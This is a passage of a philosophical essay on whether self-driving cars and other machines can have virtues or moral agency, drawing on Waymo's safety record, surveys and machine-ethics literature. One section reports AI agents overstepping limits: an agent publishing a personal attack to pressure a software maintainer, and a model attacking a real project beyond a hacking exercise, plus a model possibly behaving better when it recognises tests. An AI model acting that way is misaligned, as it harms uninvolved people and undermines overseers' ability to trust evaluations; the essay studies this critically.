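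ZX-21, the robot with moral judgement, has a better claim than Q to be a moral agent. Q can suffer, so it has a claim to be something that others can wrong. The drivers' gentleness towards Q therefore looks more like consideration for a possible victim than respect for a good driver. Yu and colleagues also suggest that a very capable machine may seem threatening. This fits the results of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to increase moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to increase the sense of threat.

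The study by Yu and colleagues provides little evidence about what drivers believe about real cars. The researchers told participants that Q had feelings, and anyone who failed the questions about the descriptions could not continue. Each person also rated both robots, so many could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. People who say they would be patient with Q may behave differently when a real car repeatedly brakes in front of them.

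### Telling an AI driver from a human one

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, drove 69 passengers around a 3.4-km circuit of public road in Guangzhou, China, in three stages. A thick black curtain hid the front of the car. Either a human or WeRide's self-driving software drove each stage, and afterwards the passengers said whether they thought the driver was an AI or a human, or that they weren't sure.

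With "AI" scored as 0, "not sure" as 0.5 and "human" as 1, random answers would average 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average was 0.26 to 0.40 when the software drove and 0.38 to 0.55 when the human did. Passengers therefore tended to identify the software correctly but did not recognise the human as human. The intervals overlap slightly, so this is better evidence that passengers suspected the software than that they could reliably tell it from a person. A third of the passengers worked for WeRide, and current software may do better or worse.

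Passengers' ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly between the two drivers, so obviously bad driving doesn't seem to have given the software away. One passenger did remark that the car had stopped rather abruptly at traffic lights. Li and colleagues found that the more passengers' emotions had changed since before the ride, the more likely they were to think the driver was human. The researchers conjecture that the software lacked some ability to work out what other people are thinking, but the test didn't measure that ability.

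This test reveals very little about virtue because, like the moral Turing test that Berberich and Diepold proposed, it measures how closely a machine resembles people, not how good it is. But hiding the driver removes the label that lowered the AI's ratings in the JD scenarios. Researchers could keep the driver hidden and ask passengers how considerate the driver was, preferably on a route with parked vans and hedges.

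### How cars compare with other machines

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant rated half the list on scales from 0 to 100.

A Tesla with Full Self-Driving, a system that drives under human supervision, scored 54.58 for moral agency, the highest of any AI and not significantly different from a chimpanzee. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored 23.20 and an adult human 94.28. A robotic puppy called Jennie scored highest of the AIs for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, but only 16.87, and the car scored significantly lower. People also thought the car deserved less moral concern than an ant.

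People therefore seem to regard a self-driving car as something that can do wrong but can hardly be wronged. This is an odd combination if moral agency requires feeling, though the questions may partly explain it. The score for moral agency averaged two answers, one about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and one about how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. When asked about a car harming someone, people may think only of how terrible that would be. If so, a car, which can kill, would score higher than a Roomba, which can't, even among people who regard both as appliances.

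The scores for planning and self-control support this explanation. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and can deceive other players, scored highest among the AIs on those abilities, at 39.42, but fairly low on moral agency. If people had been rating only how well each machine could make decisions, Cicero's moral agency score should have been higher.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which collected 3,500 responses across 2021 and 2023. People perceived more mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, and felt more concern for its wellbeing. About one in five thought that some existing AI was sentient. Ladak and colleagues add that one in ten thought ChatGPT was sentient, although in their own study its average score for pleasure and pain was about the same as a rock's.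 Some people may still think the machine feels when the average is that low, and the same may be true of the car.

Much of this research relies on people recruited through the online platform Prolific, and they may not be typical. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* checked this in November and December 2024 by surveying 1,510 adults from Prolific and 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos. The surveys were about AI in general, so the ratings by Ladak and colleagues are more informative about cars.

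### Do respondents mean it literally?

In the study by Ladak and colleagues, an ordinary dinner plate scored 9.33 out of 100 for moral agency, though presumably few people think a plate is even slightly responsible for what it does. Some participants may have been careless with the slider, and others may have looked for a sensible way to answer a strange question. The car scored far higher, but its score may also include answers that nobody meant literally.

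Some scales don't distinguish between believing that a machine feels emotions and believing that it only mimics them. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment by Zhang and Zhao with 447 people in China. One of its measures, "perceived moral emotion", covers the belief that a machine can feel or express concern for others, even if the feelings are simulated. Someone who thinks a car feels worried and someone who thinks it only plays a worried voice could both give it a high score.

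People's actions are not much clearer evidence of how they judge a machine's character than their words. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues report nine experiments in which people played economic games with another person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but were less inclined to cooperate in return. They may have credited it with functional virtue, believing that it would reliably cooperate but that not cooperating with it would let nobody down. Or they may have thought it was truly kind but had no use for the winnings.

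In another study, reported in PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (2023), participants treated bots better than their beliefs seemed to require. They knew that the bots had no desire for money but acted as if the bots wanted it. One explanation is that participants were showing other people how trustworthy they were. A driver who waves a robotaxi through a junction may likewise be showing his passengers that he is trustworthy.

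Nicholas Epley, who worked on the Iris study, gives a reason to take such responses more seriously. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?*, he says perceiving a mind in something "may not be mere metaphor", because our brains respond as if another mind were there. But people also flinch at film monsters they don't believe in. Pauketat and colleagues distinguish the automatic social response that computers can trigger from anthropomorphism, the deliberate attribution of human features. Passengers who relaxed when they heard Iris's voice may have had only the automatic response, without forming an opinion about whether she had a mind.

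Gamez and colleagues came closer to the question by also collecting people's explanations of their ratings. The explanations were varied and complex, so two people who gave a program the same score for honesty may have meant different things by the score.

A direct test could compare three sentences: "the nurse is considerate", "the sea is cruel" and "the car is considerate". Researchers would ask people how true each sentence is, then whether it would be more accurate to say that the thing only behaves as if it had that trait. People would probably keep the original sentence for the nurse and prefer the "as if" version for the sea. If they also preferred the "as if" version for the car, they had meant "considerate" as a metaphor. If they kept the original sentence for the car, expected the car to slow for hedges and denied that it cared about anyone, they meant functional virtue.

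### Whether shared usage settles the question

If this test showed that most people call cars considerate and mean it literally, one could argue that the question is settled. Words have no meaning apart from how people use them, on this argument, so competent English speakers could hardly all be wrong to call a car considerate. Gamez and colleagues note that on "relational" views, which base membership of the moral community on how people relate to a being, virtuous machines would count as members, even though people ascribe virtue to them more weakly than to humans.

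Usage settles what a word means, but not whether the word is true of a given thing. People used to call whales fish. They were right if "fish" then meant any animal that lives and swims in the sea, though it didn't follow that whales had gills. If the word meant an animal with gills, they were wrong, however many of them agreed. Similarly, "considerate" may be true of many cars if it loses its link with caring, as words can when a metaphor becomes literal. But if it still implies caring, a majority can be mistaken in applying it to cars.

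The experiments give another reason not to judge a car's character by people's ratings. Iris drove exactly as the unnamed car did, yet people rated her smarter and better at anticipating events. If ratings determined a car's foresight, playing a recording would have improved it. A defender of the usage view can reply that people's judgments count only after they have learned the facts and thought them over. That is more plausible, but people would need to know, among other things, whether the car also slows for hedges, and whether it keeps doing so on other streets and after the next software update.

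## Whether deployed machines show stable traits

A virtue is a stable disposition, so a machine can have one, even in the functional sense, only if its behavior is consistent enough to count as a trait. A driver who slows for the van outside the school on Monday but races past it on Tuesday, for example, isn't considerate.

Steady conduct can vary with the situation. A considerate driver goes faster on an empty industrial estate than outside a school, but her readiness to take account of people who might get hurt has to stay the same. An observer can test for that readiness by moving her to unfamiliar surroundings, or by putting her under pressure so that she has to give something up to drive carefully. The observer can also find out how she drives when she thinks nobody is watching, since a driver who slows only for speed cameras is just avoiding fines.

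### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. By the same comparison, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's figures give little sign that its cars cause rear-end collisions by being overcautious and driving too slowly. The cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have been in about 169. The improvement is much larger at intersections, with 15 crashes instead of 404.

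The results of an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favour the cars, though less strongly. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes for its cars there, but its figures count a different kind of crash and run 18 months later.

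All this is good evidence of reliability. Julia Driver, who defines a moral virtue as a trait that systematically produces good in normal circumstances, might require little more for virtue. But the same evidence is weaker evidence of care, even if "care" means only a functional readiness to protect people.

One reason is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but that nobody has good figures for how far they drive. Some of the 82% may therefore come from comparing the software with impaired drivers.

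Crash counts leave out risky driving that doesn't end in a crash. Suppose a child runs out from behind one in 10,000 parked vans, and a car passes 5,000 parked vans too fast to stop in time. The car has about a 60% chance of never hitting anyone, and its record would then look the same as that of a car that slowed down every time. Researchers could better judge whether a car drives carefully by measuring its speed past parked vans when no one runs out.

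An average can also hide bad conduct in rare situations. Suppose an unusual hazard occurs on one mile in 100,000, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate. In 271.3 million miles, they would meet the hazard on about 2,700 miles and have an expected 0.1 injury crashes on those miles, so the overall rate would barely change.

### Closed lanes and patrol cars

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had much of their trouble in 2026. On May 18, seven of them drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo suspended its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles to change the software, and began returning them to freeways in July.

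On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market. It said that the Route 101 encounters had involved no collisions or injuries.

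Waymo filed two further recalls on November 19, one of them over incidents involving closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's cars had been in eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9. The next day, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

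Eleven incidents in six weeks, after an update meant to prevent them, look more like a disposition than bad luck, though Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

It is less clear which disposition the cars showed. In the June recall filing, which Freedom Bunker quotes, Waymo said that its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise a closure lacks information, and a considerate driver could make the same mistake in fog. A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid another hazard has given too little weight to the people who may be working there. Engineers could distinguish these faults by marking the lane as closed in the car's map. If the car then stayed out, it had lacked only information. If it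 still drove in whenever the open lanes looked difficult, its priorities would be at fault.

The car on Interstate 280 presumably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them. In the video, its turn signal is on at one point. It seems to have followed a rule of courtesy while missing why the officers were in the road.

The other November recall is closer to the case of the parked van. According to AutoSpies, on May 8 a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car failed to allow for an officer it had obeyed a moment earlier, while a considerate driver allows even for a child she has never seen. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on November 6.

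If a car fails in unfamiliar conditions, its record on city streets still counts, but the trait has to be described more narrowly, perhaps as "careful on mapped city streets". Quartz (2026) notes a similar limit in Waymo's safety data, which come entirely from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. Such a narrow disposition is still useful, but people value virtue partly because it extends to situations a person has never practised. If Waymo has to correct its cars separately for flooded roads, closed lanes and hand signals, each correction covers one more situation but gives little reason to expect good conduct in the next.

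Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses, which are common on city streets, so unfamiliar roads can't explain all of their failures. The Straits Times reports that the company issued a software fix late in 2025, but that federal regulators are now investigating because most of the violations came after it.

Whether a car behaves well when nobody is watching is usually an easier question. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars drive differently when an inspector is present, but a thermostat also works the same way whether or not it is observed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did behave differently under inspection, because their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The engineers were responsible for that deceit, rather than the cars.

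The same dependence on engineers makes it hard to call a car's character stable. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive confidently. A person may become more aggressive over years of commuting, but a company can make the same change to thousands of cars with one update and reverse it with the next.

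### Character training in language models

Some developers of language models openly try to give their models character. Anthropic calls part of its work on Claude "character training". In a document quoted by Love of All Wisdom, the company writes that it wants the model to understand its goals and circumstances so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to find the best action where such rules would fail. If the training works, the model should act well in situations that nobody listed in advance.

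Asking a language model about itself is the quickest way to look for a trait, but consistent answers are evidence of little beyond a consistent way of answering. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tasks that should reveal the same traits. Training models to follow instructions made their answers more stable, but the answers did not reliably predict what the models did in the tasks. Assigning a model a persona changed its description of itself as intended, but changed its behaviour little or inconsistently.

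How models behave matters more now that they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Anthropic described one case in which an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic's researchers have also run simulations to look for similar harmful behavior in models from six developers. These simulations can show that a model is capable of behaving badly under pressure, but not how often it does so in ordinary work, because the researchers choose the situations most likely to cause bad behavior.

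In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it attacked a software project unrelated to the test, though no harm resulted.

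The institute's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often continued the attack even in circumstances where it said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm real people. Most of the other models they tested did the same, generally to a lesser extent.

This resembles weakness of will, except that a weak-willed person has her better judgement in mind while she acts against it. During an attack, Mythos 5 often didn't consider harm, or argued on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the model has one disposition when it gives an opinion about an attack and another when an attack would help it finish a job.

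The second disposition may be fairly stable. In an earlier review of several security incidents, Anthropic named "recklessness" as a recurring problem in its models, having already reported milder forms. It defined recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Because the definition refers only to conduct, this amounts to a claim of functional vice. A model can have some sort of character even if it isn't the one its makers describe.

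Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations, but the reason is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues think one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, may have improved partly because it notices more often that somebody might be testing it. A language model can learn to recognise tests on its own, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect them. When a model can recognise a test, its good conduct there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

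Other tests have had better results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed instances. A model that is trustworthy in that job may still be reckless in a hacking exercise, just as a car that drives carefully on city streets may enter closed freeway lanes.

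### Whether people have stable traits

Some philosophers doubt that even people have stable, general character traits. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that we attribute conduct to character when the situation explains it better, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allowed that people have "local" traits, such as being honest in examinations, but found little evidence for general honesty or compassion. This view, called situationism, challenges virtue ethics because it suggests that hardly anyone has the dispositions the theory recommends.

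One of its best-known pieces of evidence is an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, published in 1973 as *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger after two religious men have passed him by. The others were to speak about careers for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The experimenters varied how much of a hurry the student was in:

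| What the student heard before leaving | Share who offered help |
|---|---|
| There were a few minutes to spare | 63% |
| The assistant was ready, so go right over | 45% |
| He was already late | 10% |

Of the students who were going to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The 10% figure represents one student out of ten, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, being a few minutes late seems to have greatly influenced people who had chosen a religious vocation.

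Virtue ethicists have several replies. Aristotle never thought most people were virtuous, so an experiment in which most hurried people fail to help doesn't refute him. Gopal Sreenivasan adds that a single occasion can't measure a disposition, and that the test is fair only if the person sees the situation as one that calls for the trait. Rachana Kamtekar objects that situationists look for isolated tendencies to behave in a certain way, whereas a virtue belongs to a person's whole way of reasoning about what to do. The late students may also have felt torn, because somebody was waiting for them. Darley and Batson themselves thought this conflict, rather than callousness, could explain why some didn't stop.

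The problem of judging from a single occasion is easier to solve with machines. Researchers could surprise each seminarian with the groaning man only once, but they can restart a model from the same point as often as they like and change one detail each time. They can do the same with a car's software in a simulator. So we should eventually be able to know more about a machine's consistency than about most people's.

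The replies don't clearly excuse Mythos 5. The late students only failed to help, while the model attacked somebody. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Harman and Doris also discuss, are a closer comparison. Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and in the best-known version 26 out of 40 continued to the highest level. When Milgram described the procedure to 110 other people, all of them predicted that they would stop. What people say about their own values can be as poor a guide to how they act under pressure as what a model says about its values.

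### The standard for machines

It would be unfair to call a neighbour considerate because he waves when he lets people out, but to let one failure under strange conditions disqualify a car. If one lapse rules out a virtue, hardly anyone has any. Human lapses don't strengthen the case that cars have virtues, though. If the situationists are right, people should be slower to attribute virtues to each other.

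The case for a higher standard is stronger when deciding whether to allow a car on the road. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars should be "held to a higher standard". One good reason is that the same fault can affect many cars at once. A seminarian's hurry affects whoever is lying in his path, but Waymo's closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles, three of which drove into the same closure on the same day.

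A higher standard can apply only to certain situations, and it doesn't have to require perfection. Doris advises people to rely less on their character and to avoid situations in which they are likely to behave badly. A man who wants to remain faithful, for example, should turn down dinner with a colleague who has been flirting with him. California applied much the same advice to Waymo, letting the cars keep driving in the city, where their record is good, and keeping them off the freeways. The man shows some practical wisdom because he recognizes his own weakness, but it was a regulator and a company that recognized the weakness of Waymo's cars.

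## Moral agency and responsibility

California imposed its freeway ban because of how Waymo's cars drove, but the company had to obey it. Most people would find this natural, because they think a car can drive badly but only people and companies can be held responsible for it. In adult humans, being able to do wrong and being open to blame for it nearly always go together. Much of the argument about machines is over whether a machine could do wrong without being open to blame.

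### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor drew up the most widely used classification. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes these kinds of agent:

- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine that gives out the right money has "a kind of built in virtue", which comes from its programming and hardware and not from habit.
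- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can also justify many of its judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adults are the standard example.

Every car is an ethical impact agent, and a car with a fixed rule about parked vehicles is also an implicit agent. The planner that weighs harm to a child against delay is harder to classify, because an engineer made most of the ethical decisions by choosing the weights. Formosa and Ryan would probably call it an explicit agent with a very narrow range, which is how *Making Moral Machines* describes a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

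He also thinks explicit agents could do without consciousness and free will. A chess program plays chess without being conscious. People need free will partly to resist temptation, and engineers could build robots that feel no temptation. Such robots would be "more like angels than us". But Aristotle wouldn't praise the gods for temperance, and a car without temptations might likewise deserve no credit for driving perfectly.

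Some critics reject the middle of the scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that explicit and full agents are the same, because nothing can recognise ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts "moral factors", parts of a social arrangement that have moral implications. This term seems about right for the car with the fixed rule. It also applies to the parked van, which nobody would blame for hiding the child.

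### Doing wrong without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. At that level, it must be interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). A car that learns might therefore count as an agent to someone who describes only its speed and position, but not to an engineer who describes every line of its code.

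By one definition, an agent is morally good only if all its actions respect a threshold that people set on the features they observe, and a single violation makes it evil. Suppose the threshold for the toy planner is an expected harm of 2, where expected harm is the chance of a hidden child multiplied by the harm figure. When the chance is one in 1,000, the planner slows, and the expected harm is 1. When the chance is one in 4,000, it keeps its speed to save three seconds, and the expected harm is 2.5. The second action makes the car evil under this definition, even if it has slowed for a thousand vans that were more likely to hide a child.

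Véliz reports that Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for the good or evil it is the source of, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. This approach has a practical advantage, because investigators can establish that a car drove wrongly before they know whose fault it was. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying a proper target for praise or blame. The dispute is partly about words, since "accountable" here means little more than "the source of". But most people who hear that a car is accountable for an injury will think the question of blame is settled.

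### Feeling and the standing to be blamed

The zombies in Véliz's title come from a thought experiment about beings physically identical to people but with no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and apologise exactly as we do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as a partial, real version of these creatures, and argues roughly as follows:

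1. A moral agent governs itself by responding to reasons, and answers to others for what it does.
2. Both require the agent to value things and to understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that feels can value anything, and only a being that knows pain from experience can understand what hurting someone means.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

Some of Véliz's support for this is out of date. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. People now often talk language models out of a plan, and the models sometimes refuse tasks on moral grounds. Véliz can answer that the models still don't respond to reasons as reasons. In her example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it responded to the woman's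 reason.

Her argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. Moor thinks a robot without emotions might still understand people by inference, using a theory of human needs and the signs that reveal them. A car could surely infer that a collision would injure a child, but it is less clear that inference could make the injury matter to the car. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but a Kantian would disagree.

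Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. On this view, it would be irrational to punish a car that lacked such experiences, even if it understood exactly what it had done. Véliz says that locking up a robot would only be for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. Moor largely agrees about punishment but doesn't see this as a problem, because he thinks we could call such robots causally responsible and repair them.

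### Cars that need no ethics

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that cars have no moral agency and don't need any. A car doesn't need to deliberate about stop signs, because society has already settled the matter by law. The law leaves other choices to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, and in these the car can follow its owner's moral preferences. They propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers these preferences from the owner's behaviour. If someone buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental group, the bot might have the car turn off its engine at stops. In the very rare emergencies that neither the law nor the bot covers, the car would choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance would compensate the victim. They regard a car that starts to speed or tailgate as a malfunctioning tool, which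 its engineers can reprogram without the horror we would feel at rewiring a person.

This works well for stop signs but badly for the parked van. In one of Etzioni and Etzioni's examples, the law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the bot decides how much extra room to give them based on how much the owner respects other people. The same reasoning would let the owner decide whether the car slows for a child who may not be there. Etzioni and Etzioni would reply that the law leaves people free only where society has judged that the choices are not significantly harmful. But some laws leave that judgement to the driver. California's basic speed law forbids anyone to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the visibility and other conditions. A car can't reliably obey that law without something that serves the same function as prudence, though it may not need to be a moral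 agent to have it.

They also acknowledge a limit to their argument. They want people to treat smart machines as partners under human guidance. But if machines replace people and act truly on their own, they concede, we would have to treat the machines as if they were moral agents with some responsibility for their acts. Their example of a project heading that way was Google's driverless car, now Waymo's.

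### A collision at the van

Suppose a driverless taxi that its operator advertises as prudent doesn't slow down as it passes the van. A child runs out, and the car hits her and breaks her leg. The consequences depend partly on what "prudent" meant.

| If the car's prudence is | Who may deserve blame | Whom it makes sense to punish | Who can make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| a metaphor | the people who built, tested and ran the car | those people and their companies | those people and their companies |
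| a functional virtue | the same people, though the car's disposition helps to show which of them | the same, while engineers correct the car | the same, while the car can at most drive better |
| a full virtue | the car as well | the car as well, if it can lose something it values | the car as well, if it has anything to give |

If the word was a metaphor, it doesn't affect who is to blame, except that the operator may have misled passengers and parents by using it.

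A functional virtue makes it easier to trace the fault. If the harm figure was a tenth of what it should have been, the fault can be traced to whoever set it. If a camera was dirty, it can be traced to whoever maintained the car. But a learned policy might have slowed for every van in testing and then failed to slow for this one, for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because it makes no sense to blame the car and no person seems fully to blame.

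Formosa and Ryan think that regulation or convention can close responsibility gaps. They cite a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance policy on everyone who uses automated vehicles, and Nyholm's comparison with dog owners, who can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them. The comparison suits a learned policy, since an owner doesn't write a dog's dispositions either. These approaches deal with compensation better than with anger. Danaher has pointed out a "retribution gap", in which people want to see a particular culprit punished, and an insurance fund doesn't satisfy that desire.

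A fully virtuous car would have slowed, so this collision would be evidence of a lapse or of a character that was never fully prudent. But even a fully virtuous car could hit a child through no fault of its own. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver in this position, who feels something that no bystander feels, however sorry, and who may want to make amends. A fully virtuous car would presumably feel this too, but a car with only functional virtue would not, so any apology would have to come from the company.

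Even if an autonomous car were a moral agent, the company that deployed it would still be responsible for injuries it caused. A human taxi driver is a moral agent, but when he carelessly injures somebody at work, his employer usually has to pay. Blaming the car would not reduce the blame on the people who put it on the road.

### Virtue by proxy

When the car does slow for the van, we can also praise the car's designers, who thought about hidden children and gave the car a way to act on their concern. On this view, which we can call virtue by proxy, the consideration is real but belongs to the designers. We already talk about buildings this way, as when we call a ramp beside the library steps considerate because its architect was considerate.

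The idea that a car can be a proxy for human virtue fits a hand-written rule best, because we can ask the person who wrote it why. A committee that mainly feared lawsuits may have set the weights in a cost function, in which case the car is a proxy for financial prudence. The care in an imitation policy comes from thousands of recorded drivers, most of whom don't know they contributed. Designers also never see the particular street where the car is driving. They can supply a general concern for children, but Aristotle's practical wisdom lies in recognizing that a particular van outside a particular school calls for that concern.

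A car could instead be a proxy for its user. Nyholm describes Jason Millar's proposal that people should choose their car's ethical settings, and Patrick Lin's reply that this is a terrible idea because some owners might choose settings based on racist views. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which people could choose to be more altruistic than the rules require. An owner could then give up more than the usual three seconds at the van, but not fewer. Giving people some choice might also make it easier to hold them responsible for the results.

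Nyholm's own suggestion for virtue ethics is to design cars that make their users more careful. He takes it from Coeckelbergh, who argues that a car's design affects how carefully people use it and how responsible they feel for it. For example, a car that drives under supervision could tell the driver that a van is blocking its view and ask her to look, instead of slowing silently. She might then start to notice vans herself. But this would help little in a driverless taxi, where the passenger has no controls. Nyholm also notes that Danaher expects automation to have the opposite effect, because people who hand over their tasks may become less capable moral agents.

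### Moral crumple zones

Keeping a person in charge can also be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

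In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, the first such death of a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She only partly fits Elish's idea, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and only she was convicted.

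With no safety driver in the car, the machine itself could become the crumple zone that absorbs the blame. Véliz warns that if people wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) discuss "agency laundering", in which companies distance themselves from results they are responsible for. They give the example of Air Canada, which tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot but was held responsible for it, as it would be for information on its website.

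People harmed by an autonomous car may not be satisfied with punishing a human instead. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that when a robot seems to have hurt people, they can't simply choose to be satisfied by punishing its developer. They also describe research in which people wanted to punish an AI but were mostly unwilling to grant it the assets or independence that punishment would require. A court may have to take account of the wish to punish a car, but that wish is poor evidence that the car deserves punishment.

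Virtue words are also useful, so a ban on them would have drawbacks. A team told to make a car "slow for parked vans" can stop once the car does that, but a team told to make it "prudent about what it cannot see" has a reason to test hedges too. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar language, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Unlike an advertisement that calls a car careful, the Act also makes a company answerable for how the car drives, so the word is unlikely to shift blame to the car.

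### Whether to build moral machines

Some philosophers would avoid these problems by not building moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, found the usual reasons for giving robots moral reasoning inadequate and called for a moratorium on selling such robots. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists, replied that their work had value, though they had different reasons for doing it. Formosa and Ryan answered the objections one by one.

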